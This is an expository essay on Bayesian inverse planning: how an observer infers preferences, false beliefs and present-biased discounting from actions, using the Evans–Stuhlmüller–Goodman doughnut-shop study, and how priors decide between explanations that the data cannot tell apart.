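# How priors and data decide between bias and preference in inverse planning

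## Inverse planning and agents who make systematic errors

Inverse planning infers what a person wants, what she believes and where she goes wrong from her actions alone. The observer starts with a model of planning, which predicts actions from preferences and beliefs, and runs it backwards to find which preferences and beliefs could have produced the observed actions. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, and economists do it by estimating dynamic discrete choice models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the work in machine learning and economics. It finds that the two fields use closely related mathematics and share the difficulty that several different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour.

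A woman leaves home at lunchtime and walks along the road to a vegetarian café. On the way she stops at a doughnut shop and has lunch there. Perhaps she likes doughnuts more than anything the café serves and was heading for the shop from the start. Perhaps she would rather have eaten at the café and set out to do so, but gave in to temptation when she reached the shop. Or perhaps she didn't know the shop was there, and chose the café as the best place she knew of before she saw something she liked better.

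Suppose a friend, or an app on her phone, wants to help her with lunch tomorrow. If she simply likes doughnuts, it should point out the nearest doughnut shop. If she gave in to temptation, that suggestion makes matters worse, and a route that avoids the shop would help her more. If she did not know about the shop, she needs a better map. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. A helper has to keep this distinction in mind. The paper lists choices between now and later among the situations where the two are likely to differ.

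One lunch does not show which reading is right. A Bayesian observer will still assign each a probability, and the central question is whether those probabilities come from the walk itself or from what the observer assumed before seeing it.

### Planning with random slips

A sequential decision problem consists of states, actions and utilities. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the woman stands and which places are open. An action, such as a step up the road, takes her from one state to the next, and the outcome is sometimes partly random. The utility U(s, a) measures how much she values taking action a in state s. Walking has roughly zero utility and eating has high utility, so she has to judge each step by where it leads.

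Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the expected utility of an action as what it yields at once plus what she can expect afterwards:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[ EU(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action she will take there, and E is an average over everything that might happen. The definition is recursive, because to value a step now she has to forecast her next choice, which requires forecasting the choice after that, and so on until the walk ends.

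An ideal planner would always take the action with the highest expected utility. Real people take wrong turns, and a model that gave wrong turns a probability of zero would break down at the first one. So the agent chooses by a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

C(a; s) ∝ exp( α · EU(s, a) )

The noise parameter α ranges from zero, where the agent picks at random, to infinity, where she always picks the best option. If two options differ by one unit of utility, she picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3. She also makes fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is larger, so at α = 1 she picks the better option 95% of the time if the difference is three units.

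Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always does what is best for her, but some of her reasons are passing influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, her choices look exactly like softmax choices to the observer. The noise then represents the observer's ignorance, and α is one over the scale of the unseen influences. Ordinary people also seem to allow for noise in one another's choices. In an experiment in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants did not expect the people they were watching to maximise utility perfectly.

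Softmax noise does not explain repeated mistakes well. Whenever α is above zero, the agent is more likely to choose the better of two options, so noise can make choices less consistent but cannot make the agent usually choose the worse one. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. An observer who allows only for random error has to conclude that this person prefers smoking. The observer may predict the person's behavior very well but will be wrong about what the person values. To do better, the model needs to include errors that push choices in a consistent direction.

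### Discounting and changes of mind

One such error concerns time. Most people prefer to have a good thing now rather than later. The standard economic model, exponential discounting, represents this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which multiplies utility once for every period of delay. An exponential discounter is impatient, but her preference between two rewards doesn't change as their dates approach. If she chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, she compares 100 with 110δ. If both sums are delayed by thirty days, she compares 100δ³⁰ with 110δ³¹, and her preference is the same because δ³⁰ cancels.

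Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference as the outcomes get closer. It gives an outcome at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how steeply value falls. Evans and colleagues describe a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If a dollar is one unit of utility and k = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100. Thirty days ahead, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. The two options are worth the same, 10 each, when the $100 is nine days away, and after that she prefers the $100. With these sums, any k above 0.1 produces a reversal.

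Economists more often use a simpler version, the quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ model. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), trace it to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968 on how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. Total utility from the standpoint of period t is

Uₜ = uₜ + β( δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + … )

The long-run discount factor δ works as before. The present-bias parameter β, also between 0 and 1, discounts everything later than now once more, and at β = 1 the model is exponential again. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, works through a case with β and δ both at 0.95 and periods of a week. From today, $100 in one week is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 = 90.25, and $110 in two weeks is worth 0.95 × 0.95² × 110 = 94.31, so the agent intends to wait. A week later the $100 is available immediately and is not discounted, while the $110 is worth 99.275, so the agent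 takes the $100. β causes this reversal, since with δ alone the $110 would have been worth 104.50 at that point and the agent would have waited.

In the hyperbolic example the change of mind came nine days ahead, but in the β-δ model it comes when the smaller reward becomes "now". The modeller therefore has to decide how long "now" lasts. Ericson and Laibson (2018) list this as an open question in *Intertemporal Choice*. They describe thirsty people who strongly preferred a drink at once to a larger one five minutes later, and household saving models that treat anything consumed this year as immediate. They also cite different estimates of β, about 0.5 from data on saving and credit-card debt and about 0.8 from an experiment with tedious tasks.

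Calling any of this a bias is itself a judgement. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias implies a prejudgment that the behavior is a mistake", whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin usually side with the long-run view, which is what a well-informed person would now want for her own future conduct. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, deny that a predictable change of mind is irrational. They argue that people negotiate between a wish to indulge and a wish to wait, and that there may be no correct answer for them to depart from.

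### Whether people see it coming

Discount weights alone do not determine what a person will do over several steps, because her plan also depends on how she expects to act later. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing in February between seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. Nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people would put the job off. A sophisticated agent foresees this change in February, while a naive agent expects to do the job on April 1 as planned.

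Evans and colleagues build the difference into the forecast of the next action. With discounting, the expected utility of an action whose consequences begin at delay d becomes

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

The naive agent predicts her later action a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if her later self will weigh things the way she does today. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ using a delay of zero, since her later self will treat that moment as the present. Both agents act with a delay of zero, so only the sophisticated agent's prediction is correct.

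A person who foresees her own lapses has a reason to restrict her later choices, as Laibson argued in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) for savers who put money where they cannot easily reach it. But O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the pleasure comes first and the cost later, a sophisticated person may give in sooner than a naive one. She knows she will give in eventually, so she sees no point in resisting today, and the same reasoning then applies to the day before. An observer therefore cannot infer that someone lacks foresight because she gives in early.

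Other people fall in between and expect some present bias in themselves, but less than they have. Ericson and Laibson describe them with a second parameter, β̂, which is the β a person expects of her future self. They report that the experiment that estimated β at about 0.8 also found β̂ close to 1, which means the participants were present-biased but hardly aware of it. The model of Evans and colleagues includes only people who are fully aware of their bias and people who are not aware of it at all.

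### False beliefs

The third reading of the doughnut lunch involves a false belief rather than weakness of will. In the model, a belief is a probability distribution p(s) over the possible states of the world. The woman might assign a probability of 0.9 to the neighbourhood having no doughnut shop and 0.1 to it having one. A belief is false if it puts most of the probability on states that do not hold.

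Someone with a false belief can still plan perfectly. Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 6 units and lunch at the café at 2, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a doughnut shop exists. Looking for the shop has an expected value of 0.6, so she is right, given her belief, to head for the café. After an observation o, she revises her belief about the state s by Bayes' rule, p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s). If she sees the shop's sign on the way, her probability that the shop exists rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and she changes course even though her tastes have stayed the same.

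### From the actions back to the person

Evans and colleagues define an agent by five components, θ = (U, p(s), Y, k, α). U is her utility function, p(s) her initial belief, k her discount parameter and α her noise parameter. Y is her type, which specifies whether she discounts naively, discounts with sophistication, or does not discount at all. Each interpretation of the lunch corresponds to a particular setting of these five components.

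If she simply likes doughnuts, then the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 2, she does not discount, and she knows where the shop is. If she did not know about the shop, only p(s) is different.

The temptation reading also needs each restaurant to have two utilities, so Evans and colleagues give each an immediate one on arrival and a delayed one a step later. Let the doughnut bring 6 and then −4, a total of 2, and let the café bring 2 and then 4, a total of 6. Suppose the café lies two steps beyond the doughnut shop, k is 1 per step, and the agent is naive. Ten steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 6/11 − 4/12 = 0.21 to her and the café 2/13 + 4/14 = 0.44, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67, so she goes into the shop. Now suppose a back street bypasses the shop but adds two steps. A sophisticated agent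 with the same tastes would foresee that she would give in at the shop, and would take the back street, because the café by that route is still worth 0.38 to her at the outset, well above the doughnut.

The observer's task is to go from the actions back to θ. Writing a₀, …, a_T for the sequence of actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a₀, …, a_T) ∝ P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability that the observer gives to each possible agent before seeing her do anything. Evans and colleagues make it uniform over a bounded range for each component. P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that this particular agent would act as the woman did. The observer calculates it by multiplying the softmax probabilities of her successive choices. The prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. It covers all five components jointly,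 so it can give probability both to a strong taste for doughnuts with no discounting and to a weaker taste with steep discounting.

Suppose an observer starts with a 60% probability that the agent likes doughnuts, 30% that it gave in to temptation and 10% that it didn't know the shop was there. When α is high, all three agents described above walk up the road and stop at the shop almost without fail, so the three likelihoods are practically equal and the posterior stays at 60%, 30% and 10%. If the observer also saw something twice as probable under temptation as under either of the other explanations, perhaps a long hesitation at the door, the posterior would be 46%, 46% and 8%.

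## The restaurant study of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman

The lunchtime walk did not change the observer's probabilities, because it was equally likely under all three explanations. Evans and colleagues worked with a similar walk but added a second branch of the doughnut shop, closer to the starting point. Someone who knows the area and simply wants a doughnut should go to the nearer branch, so a walk to the farther one should change the observer's probabilities. The general strategy is to characterise people's biases first, then account for them explicitly when inferring what people want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes this strategy as one option for dealing with systematic error.

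### The map and the two walks

The map is a grid of streets on which an agent moves one square at a time. It has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One branch, D1, is near the start, and the other, D2, is on the shortest route to the café. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but turns off at D2 and eats there. She should have gone to D1, which was closer, if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted the café. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids D2, and eats at the café.

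Alice is a naive agent who expects to walk past D2, and Beth is a sophisticated agent who knows that she would stop there. If the longer route were closed, Beth would go straight to D1, since she would end up with a doughnut anyway. If she valued the café highly enough, she would instead take the short route, correctly predicting that she could resist stopping at D2.

To infer an agent's characteristics from a walk, Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant the immediate and delayed utilities described above and placed independent, bounded uniform priors on the agent's characteristics. Before seeing a walk, the observer therefore considers steep discounters no more likely than anyone else to love doughnuts. They replaced each continuous range with a grid of values, calculated the probability of the walk for every combination, and added up the results. This calculation is exact for the agents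 on the grid, but it assigns zero probability to agents whose tastes lie outside the chosen bounds.

### Temptation when the walker knows the streets

Suppose first that the observer knows Alice has accurate beliefs and that the two doughnut branches are identical. According to the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it. It can't be worth much more, or she would not have stopped at D2.

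A simplified version shows how tight these limits are. Let a doughnut have a single utility D on arrival and the café a single utility V. Put D1 nine steps from the start, D2 ten steps and the café twelve. With hyperbolic discounting and little noise, Alice sets out for the café only if V/(1 + 12k) is greater than D/(1 + 9k). At the door of D2, with the café two steps away, she stops only if D is greater than V/(1 + 2k). Together these give

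(1 + 12k)/(1 + 9k) < V/D < 1 + 2k

At k = 1, the café must be worth between 1.3 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. At k = 0.1, the ratio must lie between 1.16 and 1.20. If k is below 1/18, a naive agent would take this walk only by accident, whatever the ratio.

The walk therefore rules out an informed, careful agent who does not discount, and it restricts the ratio of the two utilities to a band that depends on the discount parameter k. It does not determine k or where in the band the ratio lies. Within the band, the observer's probabilities mostly follow the prior. The probability that Alice was wandering about also depends on the prior on noise.

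Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants each saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had already seen the agent take two efficient walks to the café. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's walk, the explanations were that the doughnut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred doughnuts, and that the café was too far. For Beth's, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked a long walk, and that she meant to try the noodle shop.

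The first group gave its highest average score to temptation, and the second to avoiding temptation. The researchers had taken the four explanations from a pilot study in which people wrote their own, so the idea of temptation came from ordinary observers. But participants already had reason to doubt the main alternatives, because the instructions ruled out a false belief and the two earlier lunches were evidence against a simple preference for doughnuts. The experiment shows that people readily infer a lapse of self-control, or a plan to prevent one, once they know what the agent likes and what she knows. It did not test how strongly they would favour such explanations after seeing only one walk.

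### A noodle shop that turns out to be closed

In the next example, the noodle shop is closed and the observer does not know whether Beth is aware of it. She may have taken the long route to the café because she preferred noodles and found the noodle shop closed when she got there. Sophisticated avoidance of temptation and noise in her choices also remain possible explanations.

In the model's posterior, Beth's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her walk is most probable when she values noodles highly, because otherwise she would not have headed there. If she believed it was closed, her walk is equally probable whatever she thinks of noodles. So if an observer is sure that she knew about the closure, the posterior on her taste for noodles is the same as the prior.

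The temptation reading has a similar dependence between discounting and the café's value. A high value with steep discounting can explain what Beth did, and so can a moderate value with milder discounting. On the simplified map, suppose the route that avoids D2 takes fourteen steps and a doughnut is worth 4. A sophisticated agent takes this route when the café is worth between 5.8 and 8 if k is 0.5, or between 6 and 12 if k is 1. She would go straight to D1 if the café were worth less, and could safely walk past D2 instead of taking the detour if it were worth more. Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where the walk is most probable when the café's utility and the discount rate are in balance.

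In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans points out that preferences are harder to infer from people who have inaccurate beliefs or inefficient plans, and also from people who only might have them. In Beth's case, an observer who doesn't assume that she knows about the closure sees the same route, but also has to consider that she took it because she didn't know.

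Unlike the first experiment, the second did not show participants the agent's earlier lunches or tell them that the agent's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in writing, and the two doughnut branches could now differ in quality. Another 40 explained Beth's walk with the noodle shop closed. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One participant thought the agent on Alice's walk did not know there was a closer doughnut shop, and another thought he might like the second one better. A third wrote that "the temptation was too much to fight".

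To compare these answers with the model, Evans and colleagues translated the explanations into properties of an agent. An agent counts as not knowing about D1 if it assigns less than a 15% probability to D1 being open, and as mistaken about the noodle shop if it assigns more than an 85% probability to the shop being open. A preference for the farther branch means that D2 has the higher utility, and temptation means that the agent is naive or sophisticated. For each property, they calculated the marginal likelihood, the probability of the walk averaged over all agents with that property. They then rescaled the results to add up to one.

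False beliefs and preferences scored higher than time inconsistency. Most naive or sophisticated agents would not have taken these walks, because the walks require utilities in a narrow band, and the agents outside it lower the average. An agent who thinks D1 is closed will go to D2 as long as they like doughnuts enough. The ranking depends partly on the choices, because they determine which agents fit, but also on the priors on utility and discounting, which determine how many of the time-inconsistent agents fall inside the band. On the simplified map, the band for Alice is much wider at k = 1 than at k = 0.1, so a prior that favoured steep discounting would have given time inconsistency a better score.

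These scores also leave out how common each property is in the prior. If the agent's belief about D1 is uniform from 0 to 1, only 15% of agents count as ignorant, whereas about half prefer D2 to D1. A posterior for each property would include these proportions and so favour preference over ignorance by an extra factor of more than three. The properties can also overlap, since an agent may be both naive and ignorant of D1. The scores therefore measure how well each property predicts the walk, and an observer would need further assumptions to turn them into probabilities of competing explanations.

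The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for both walks. The fourth category was "other", so this agreement mainly shows that people seldom gave explanations the model could not represent, and it is a weak test of the ranking. The groups were also small. If 30% of 31 people give a given type of explanation, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and with 40 people it is about 14.

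The contrast with the first experiment is more informative. Alice took the same route in both, but temptation was the favourite explanation in the first and ranked below false beliefs and preferences in the second. Some of the difference may come from the task, since the first group scored a ready-made list of explanations and the second wrote their own. But the second group also wasn't told about Alice's earlier lunches or that she knew the streets. Without that information, her route gave them little reason to favour temptation over the other explanations.

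### Two lunches at the doughnut shop and one at the café

In the third example, the observer sees the same agent have lunch three times, twice at a branch of the doughnut shop and once at the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.05, that the agent prefers the café, whereas an observer who counts visits would conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts.

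Most of the support comes from the café lunch, for which the agent takes the same long route as Beth. That detour makes sense for someone who prefers the café but expects to give in at D2, whereas someone who prefers doughnuts would have little reason to make it. The two doughnut lunches are weaker evidence against a preference for the café than they seem, because a time-inconsistent agent may choose an option more often even though it gives her less total utility. When Evans and colleagues removed time inconsistency from the model, it inferred a preference for doughnuts. The detour could then only be random error, and that much noise made the model's predictions of future lunches very uncertain.

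If the prior treats the two restaurants alike, the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the agent prefers the café, and the three lunches raise it to 0.59. The lunches are therefore only about 1.4 times as probable if she prefers the café as they are if she prefers doughnuts. This is weak evidence, and its strength depends on the prior for noise. Evans and colleagues report that the posterior rises above 0.59 when they make high noise less probable in the prior, but they don't give the new figure.

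Some invented numbers show why this happens. Let h be the prior probability that the agent is very noisy. Suppose a noisy doughnut lover would produce these three lunches with probability 0.02, and a noisy café lover with probability 0.01. A careful café lover who avoids temptation when she can would produce them with probability 0.02, and a careful doughnut lover practically never, because of the detour. If the two preferences are equally likely at the start, then

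P(prefers café) = (0.02 − 0.01h)/(0.02 + 0.01h)

With h at 0.5, the answer is 0.60, close to the published figure. With h at 0.2 it is 0.82, and with h at 0.8 it is 0.43, so the observer concludes that the agent probably prefers doughnuts. The lunches are the same in all three cases. They rule out a careful agent who prefers doughnuts, but the split of the remaining probability depends on how much noise the observer expected. The published model may be less sensitive than this toy version, but the interval of plus or minus 0.05 still applies to only one noise prior and does not cover uncertainty about which prior to use.

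Evans and colleagues showed the three lunches to 50 people and asked which restaurant the agent preferred. Of these, 27 people (54%) answered the café. They call this a majority and report a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points. But for 50 people, 7 points is one standard error, √(0.54 × 0.46/50). The 95% interval is about plus or minus 14 points, from 40% to 68%, so the experiment does not establish that most people would say the agent prefers the café.

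The study gives some evidence against the view that people judge preferences simply by counting choices. If all the participants had done so, nearly all would have answered doughnuts, but 27 of the 50 answered the café. Evans and colleagues conclude that there is little support for a model in which people take the most frequent choice to be the most valued. Those 27 answers fit that conclusion, but the other 23 are what counting would produce.

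The closeness of 54% and 0.59 is also less impressive than it looks, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have named the café. The two numbers should match only if people answer at random in proportion to their confidence, or if their assumptions differ and happen to split them in about the same ratio.

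### Human judgement as the standard

In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues say they aim to show that observers who ignore biases make mistakes about preferences, even in simple everyday situations. Calling an inference mistaken requires a right answer to compare it with. The researchers had no real walker whose preferences they could check, so they used other people's judgements instead.

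There is a reasonable case for this. Evans and colleagues assume that people are expert at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings, and choosing a place for lunch is one. People often make such guesses about friends and relatives, and they often find out later whether they were right. In the second experiment, participants suggested false beliefs, preferences and temptation without being given a list, which suggests that the model includes the explanations that matter most in ordinary life.

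Armstrong (2020) writes in *Learning human preferences* that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about an agent's preferences, beliefs or biases, and that observation alone cannot fully supply them. If so, ordinary human judgement is a natural place to look for those assumptions. This is another reason to compare a model with human judges, since the comparison is a way to check that the model has adopted similar assumptions.

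The test is limited for the same reason. Two observers with similar priors will usually draw similar conclusions from the same walk, whether or not they are right. If people in a town took the long way to lunch because they enjoyed the exercise, judges from elsewhere might interpret the detour as avoidance of temptation, and a model that left out any pleasure in walking would produce the same interpretation. Adding participants to the third experiment would reduce the sampling error but could not reveal an error that they all shared with the model. So when the paper claims that realistic models support more accurate inferences, "more accurate" means closer to human judgement. Evans and colleagues name developing other standards and using more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

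*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses several alternatives. Its subjects are language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. From the choices in each game, the researchers jointly infer how much the player values its own payoff, the payoffs of others, equality and the environment, and how far it discounts the future, plans only one step ahead or chooses at random. They then test whether these estimates predict choices left out of the fitting and choices in the other games. They also compare the inferred preferences with the priorities they wrote into the players' instructions, using 24 profiles.

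Joint inference predicted the left-out choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and its estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. Two combinations of preference and bias can lead to the same choices in a single game, so predicting those choices well does not show which combination is right. Prediction across games is a harder test, because combinations that lead to the same choices under one set of incentives may lead to different choices under another. The written instructions are the closest thing to a known right answer, and the inferred preferences broadly matched them, with some differences between games and between language models. But Abels and colleagues cannot assume that a mismatch is an error of inference, because a language model may not act on the priorities it receives.

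## How a prior decides between explanations that fit equally well

A hundred more lunchtime walks like the first would still leave the observer's probabilities for taste, temptation and ignorance where they started, as Bayes' rule shows in terms of odds. For two explanations H₁ and H₂ and a set of observed choices D,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [ P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂) ] × [ P(H₁) / P(H₂) ]

The posterior odds are on the left and the prior odds are on the far right. The middle ratio is the Bayes factor, and the choices enter the calculation only through it.

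Most explanations have adjustable parameters θ, such as a discount parameter or the value of a café meal. P(D | H) is then the marginal likelihood from the restaurant study, an average over the prior on those parameters:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) · p(θ | H) dθ

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes this as the probability of the observed data, calculated before any data arrived. An explanation's score therefore depends on the prior on its parameters as well as on how closely it can fit the choices.

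### Explanations that predict the same choices

If two explanations without adjustable parameters give every choice the same probability, each new choice multiplies the odds between them by one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how many choices are observed.

When the models have adjustable parameters, the same result needs a further condition. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020) prove in *Uncertain Identification* that data never change the probabilities of competing models if the models can produce exactly the same distributions of data and share a prior over those distributions. One of their examples is a labour market in which an economist sees only how employment and wages vary together. One model assumes that demand for labour does not respond to wages, while the other assumes only that higher wages do not raise demand or reduce supply. Both models can match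 any pattern of variation, so if they share a prior over the patterns, an economist who gives the first model a 70% probability will still give it 70% after seeing the data.

Without that shared prior, the probabilities of two explanations can change even though neither fits better. Suppose two explanations of a woman's lunches can each produce any long-run share q of doughnut lunches. The first explanation's prior makes all values of q equally probable, while the second's makes high values more probable, with density 2q. After ten doughnut lunches in a row, the marginal likelihoods are 1/11 and 1/6, a Bayes factor of 1.83 in favour of the second. With more doughnut lunches, the factor approaches 2. The lunches show that q is high, but the factor favours the second explanation because the modeller assumed that explanation tends to produce high values of q.

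### Parameters that fit equally well

The same thing happens within a single explanation. A woman can have a doughnut now, worth 10 to her, or walk one step to a café for a meal worth V. She discounts hyperbolically, so the meal is worth V/(1 + k) to her when she chooses. She always takes the doughnut. If we assume for now that she makes no random errors, her choices show only that V is below 10(1 + k).

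Her choices have probability one under every combination of V and k below that line and probability zero under every combination above it. The posterior is therefore the prior with the part above the line removed and the rest scaled up to add to one, so the relative probabilities of combinations below the line are still the ones the modeller chose.

Let the prior on V be uniform from 0 to 20 and the prior on k uniform from 0 to some upper limit K. Before seeing any lunches, the observer assigns a 50% probability to V being above 10, which means that she prefers the café. For K = 1, the region below the line has an area of 15, of which 5 lies where V exceeds 10, so the posterior probability that she prefers the café is 5/15, or 33%. For K = 0.2, the areas are 2.2 and 0.2, which gives 9%. For K = 4, they are 75 and 35, which gives 47%. The first doughnut lunch accounts for the whole change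 from 50%, and repeating it a thousand times changes none of these figures.

Random errors make the data more informative, but they don't remove the problem. Suppose she follows the softmax rule with a noise parameter that the observer knows to be α = 0.5, and over thousands of lunches she takes the doughnut 73% of the time. That share implies that the doughnut is worth 2 units more than the discounted meal, so the discounted meal is worth c = 8. But a meal worth 8 to someone who does not discount, 12 to someone with k = 0.5 and 16 to someone with k = 1 would all lead to the same choices. The identified set is the line V = 8(1 + k). Because the likelihood depends on V and k only through c,

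p(c, k | D) = p(c | D) · p(k | c)

The lunches narrow the first factor to a spike at 8. The second factor is the prior on k for a given c, which does not depend on the data. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) finds the same pattern in the limit for much more general models, where the data only locate the region and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

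Along this line the uniform prior has a density proportional to 1 + k, because a small range of c covers a wider range of V when k is larger. The probability that she prefers the café is the share of that density where k is above 0.25:

| Prior on k | Always takes the doughnut, no errors | Takes the doughnut 73% of the time, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.2 | 9% | 0% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 33% | 81% |
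| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 47% | 89% |

In the right-hand column the observer has unlimited data of this kind, yet of two modellers who differ only in the largest k they allow, one can be certain that she prefers the doughnut while the other is fairly confident that she prefers the café. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) stresses that prior information does not move the boundary of an identified set and only makes some areas within it more likely than others. A hard upper limit on k is an extreme case because it gives part of the set zero probability. A modeller who sets K = 0.2 rules out every point on the line where she prefers the café.

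Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums up the position as "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse a model that the data do not identify, provided that the prior on all its parameters is a proper probability distribution, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. The discount parameter k comes close to this in the example. For K = 1, its average rises from 0.50 to 0.56 once the observer knows that c is below 10. After that, learning whether c is 8, 5 or 2 does not change the distribution of k.

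A posterior of this kind is easy to mistake for a finding. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) considers a parameter between 0 and 1 with a Beta(2,2) prior, a smooth hump centred on one half. If the data carry no information about the parameter, the posterior is the same as the prior. If the parameter were the present-bias parameter β, someone who saw only the posterior might read it as evidence of moderate present bias.

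Credible sets can also mislead. In the softmax example with K = 1, the 90% credible set with the highest posterior density runs from k = 0.14 to k = 1. It leaves out values below 0.14, although they fit the lunches equally well. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, Bayesian credible sets typically leave out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges. The paper recommends reporting the identified set and the prior within it alongside the credible set. For the doughnut lunches, this means reporting the line V = 8(1 + k) and the density 1 + k.

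Bayesians have disagreed about how much unidentifiability matters. San Martín and González (2010) recall Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is true of the calculation, since a proper prior always yields a posterior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, even find cases where adding a prior makes a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense when it is not identified in the frequentist sense. But someone who wants to know whether the woman likes the café still needs to know how much of the answer came from the prior.

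### Explanations that predict almost the same choices

When two explanations predict slightly different choices, enough data will overcome any prior that gives both of them some probability. The amount depends on how different the predictions are. If the true explanation gives each possible choice x a probability p(x) and its rival gives it q(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between them is

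KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln[ p(x)/q(x) ]

It is zero when the two explanations make the same predictions and positive otherwise. Kass and Raftery show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between two running scores, in which each explanation earns the log of the probability it gave to each new observation. If the choices are independent, the true explanation gains KL(p‖q) on its rival per choice, on average. To overturn prior odds of r to 1 against it, its lead has to reach ln(r), which takes about

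n ≈ ln(r) / KL(p‖q)

observations. At that point the odds are only even, and reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the truth takes about ln(20)/KL more.

Suppose the true explanation predicts a doughnut at 60% of lunches and a rival explanation predicts 55%. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0051. An observer who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the rival needs about 430 lunches to reach even odds. If the rival predicted 30% instead, the divergence would be 0.19 and the observer would need about 12 lunches.

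The number of lunches needed depends less on the prior than on how similar the predictions are. Squaring the prior odds to 81 to 1 only doubles the number, while halving the gap between the predictions, to 60% against 57.5%, quadruples it to about 1,700. The formula also gives only an average, so after 430 lunches in the first case, the Bayes factor still has about a one in seven chance of favouring the wrong explanation.

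A competing explanation with adjustable parameters is harder to rule out, because its posterior will move towards the setting that best matches the true probabilities. The relevant divergence is then the smallest one among the permitted settings. If some setting reproduces the true probabilities exactly, that divergence is zero, and no number of observations will rule the explanation out.

### One reversal and three explanations

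The doughnut example is more informative if the observer also sees the woman choose from a distance. When the doughnut is two steps away and the café is three steps away, she heads for the café. When she reaches the doughnut, with the café one step further on, she takes the doughnut.

A naive discounter with k = 1 who never slips will head for the café if V/4 exceeds 10/3 and stop for the doughnut if V/2 is less than 10, so she produces the reversal only if V is between 13.3 and 20. With a uniform prior on V from 0 to 20, a third of the possible values are in that range, so the marginal likelihood is 0.333.

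A woman who does not discount but slips on 5% of her choices can produce the same reversal. If she prefers the café, she heads for it correctly and then slips at the doughnut, with probability 0.95 × 0.05. If she prefers the doughnut, she slips at the start and then chooses correctly, with probability 0.05 × 0.95. The probability of the reversal is therefore 0.0475, whatever the value of V. The Bayes factor for discounting over slips is 0.333/0.0475, or 7.0.

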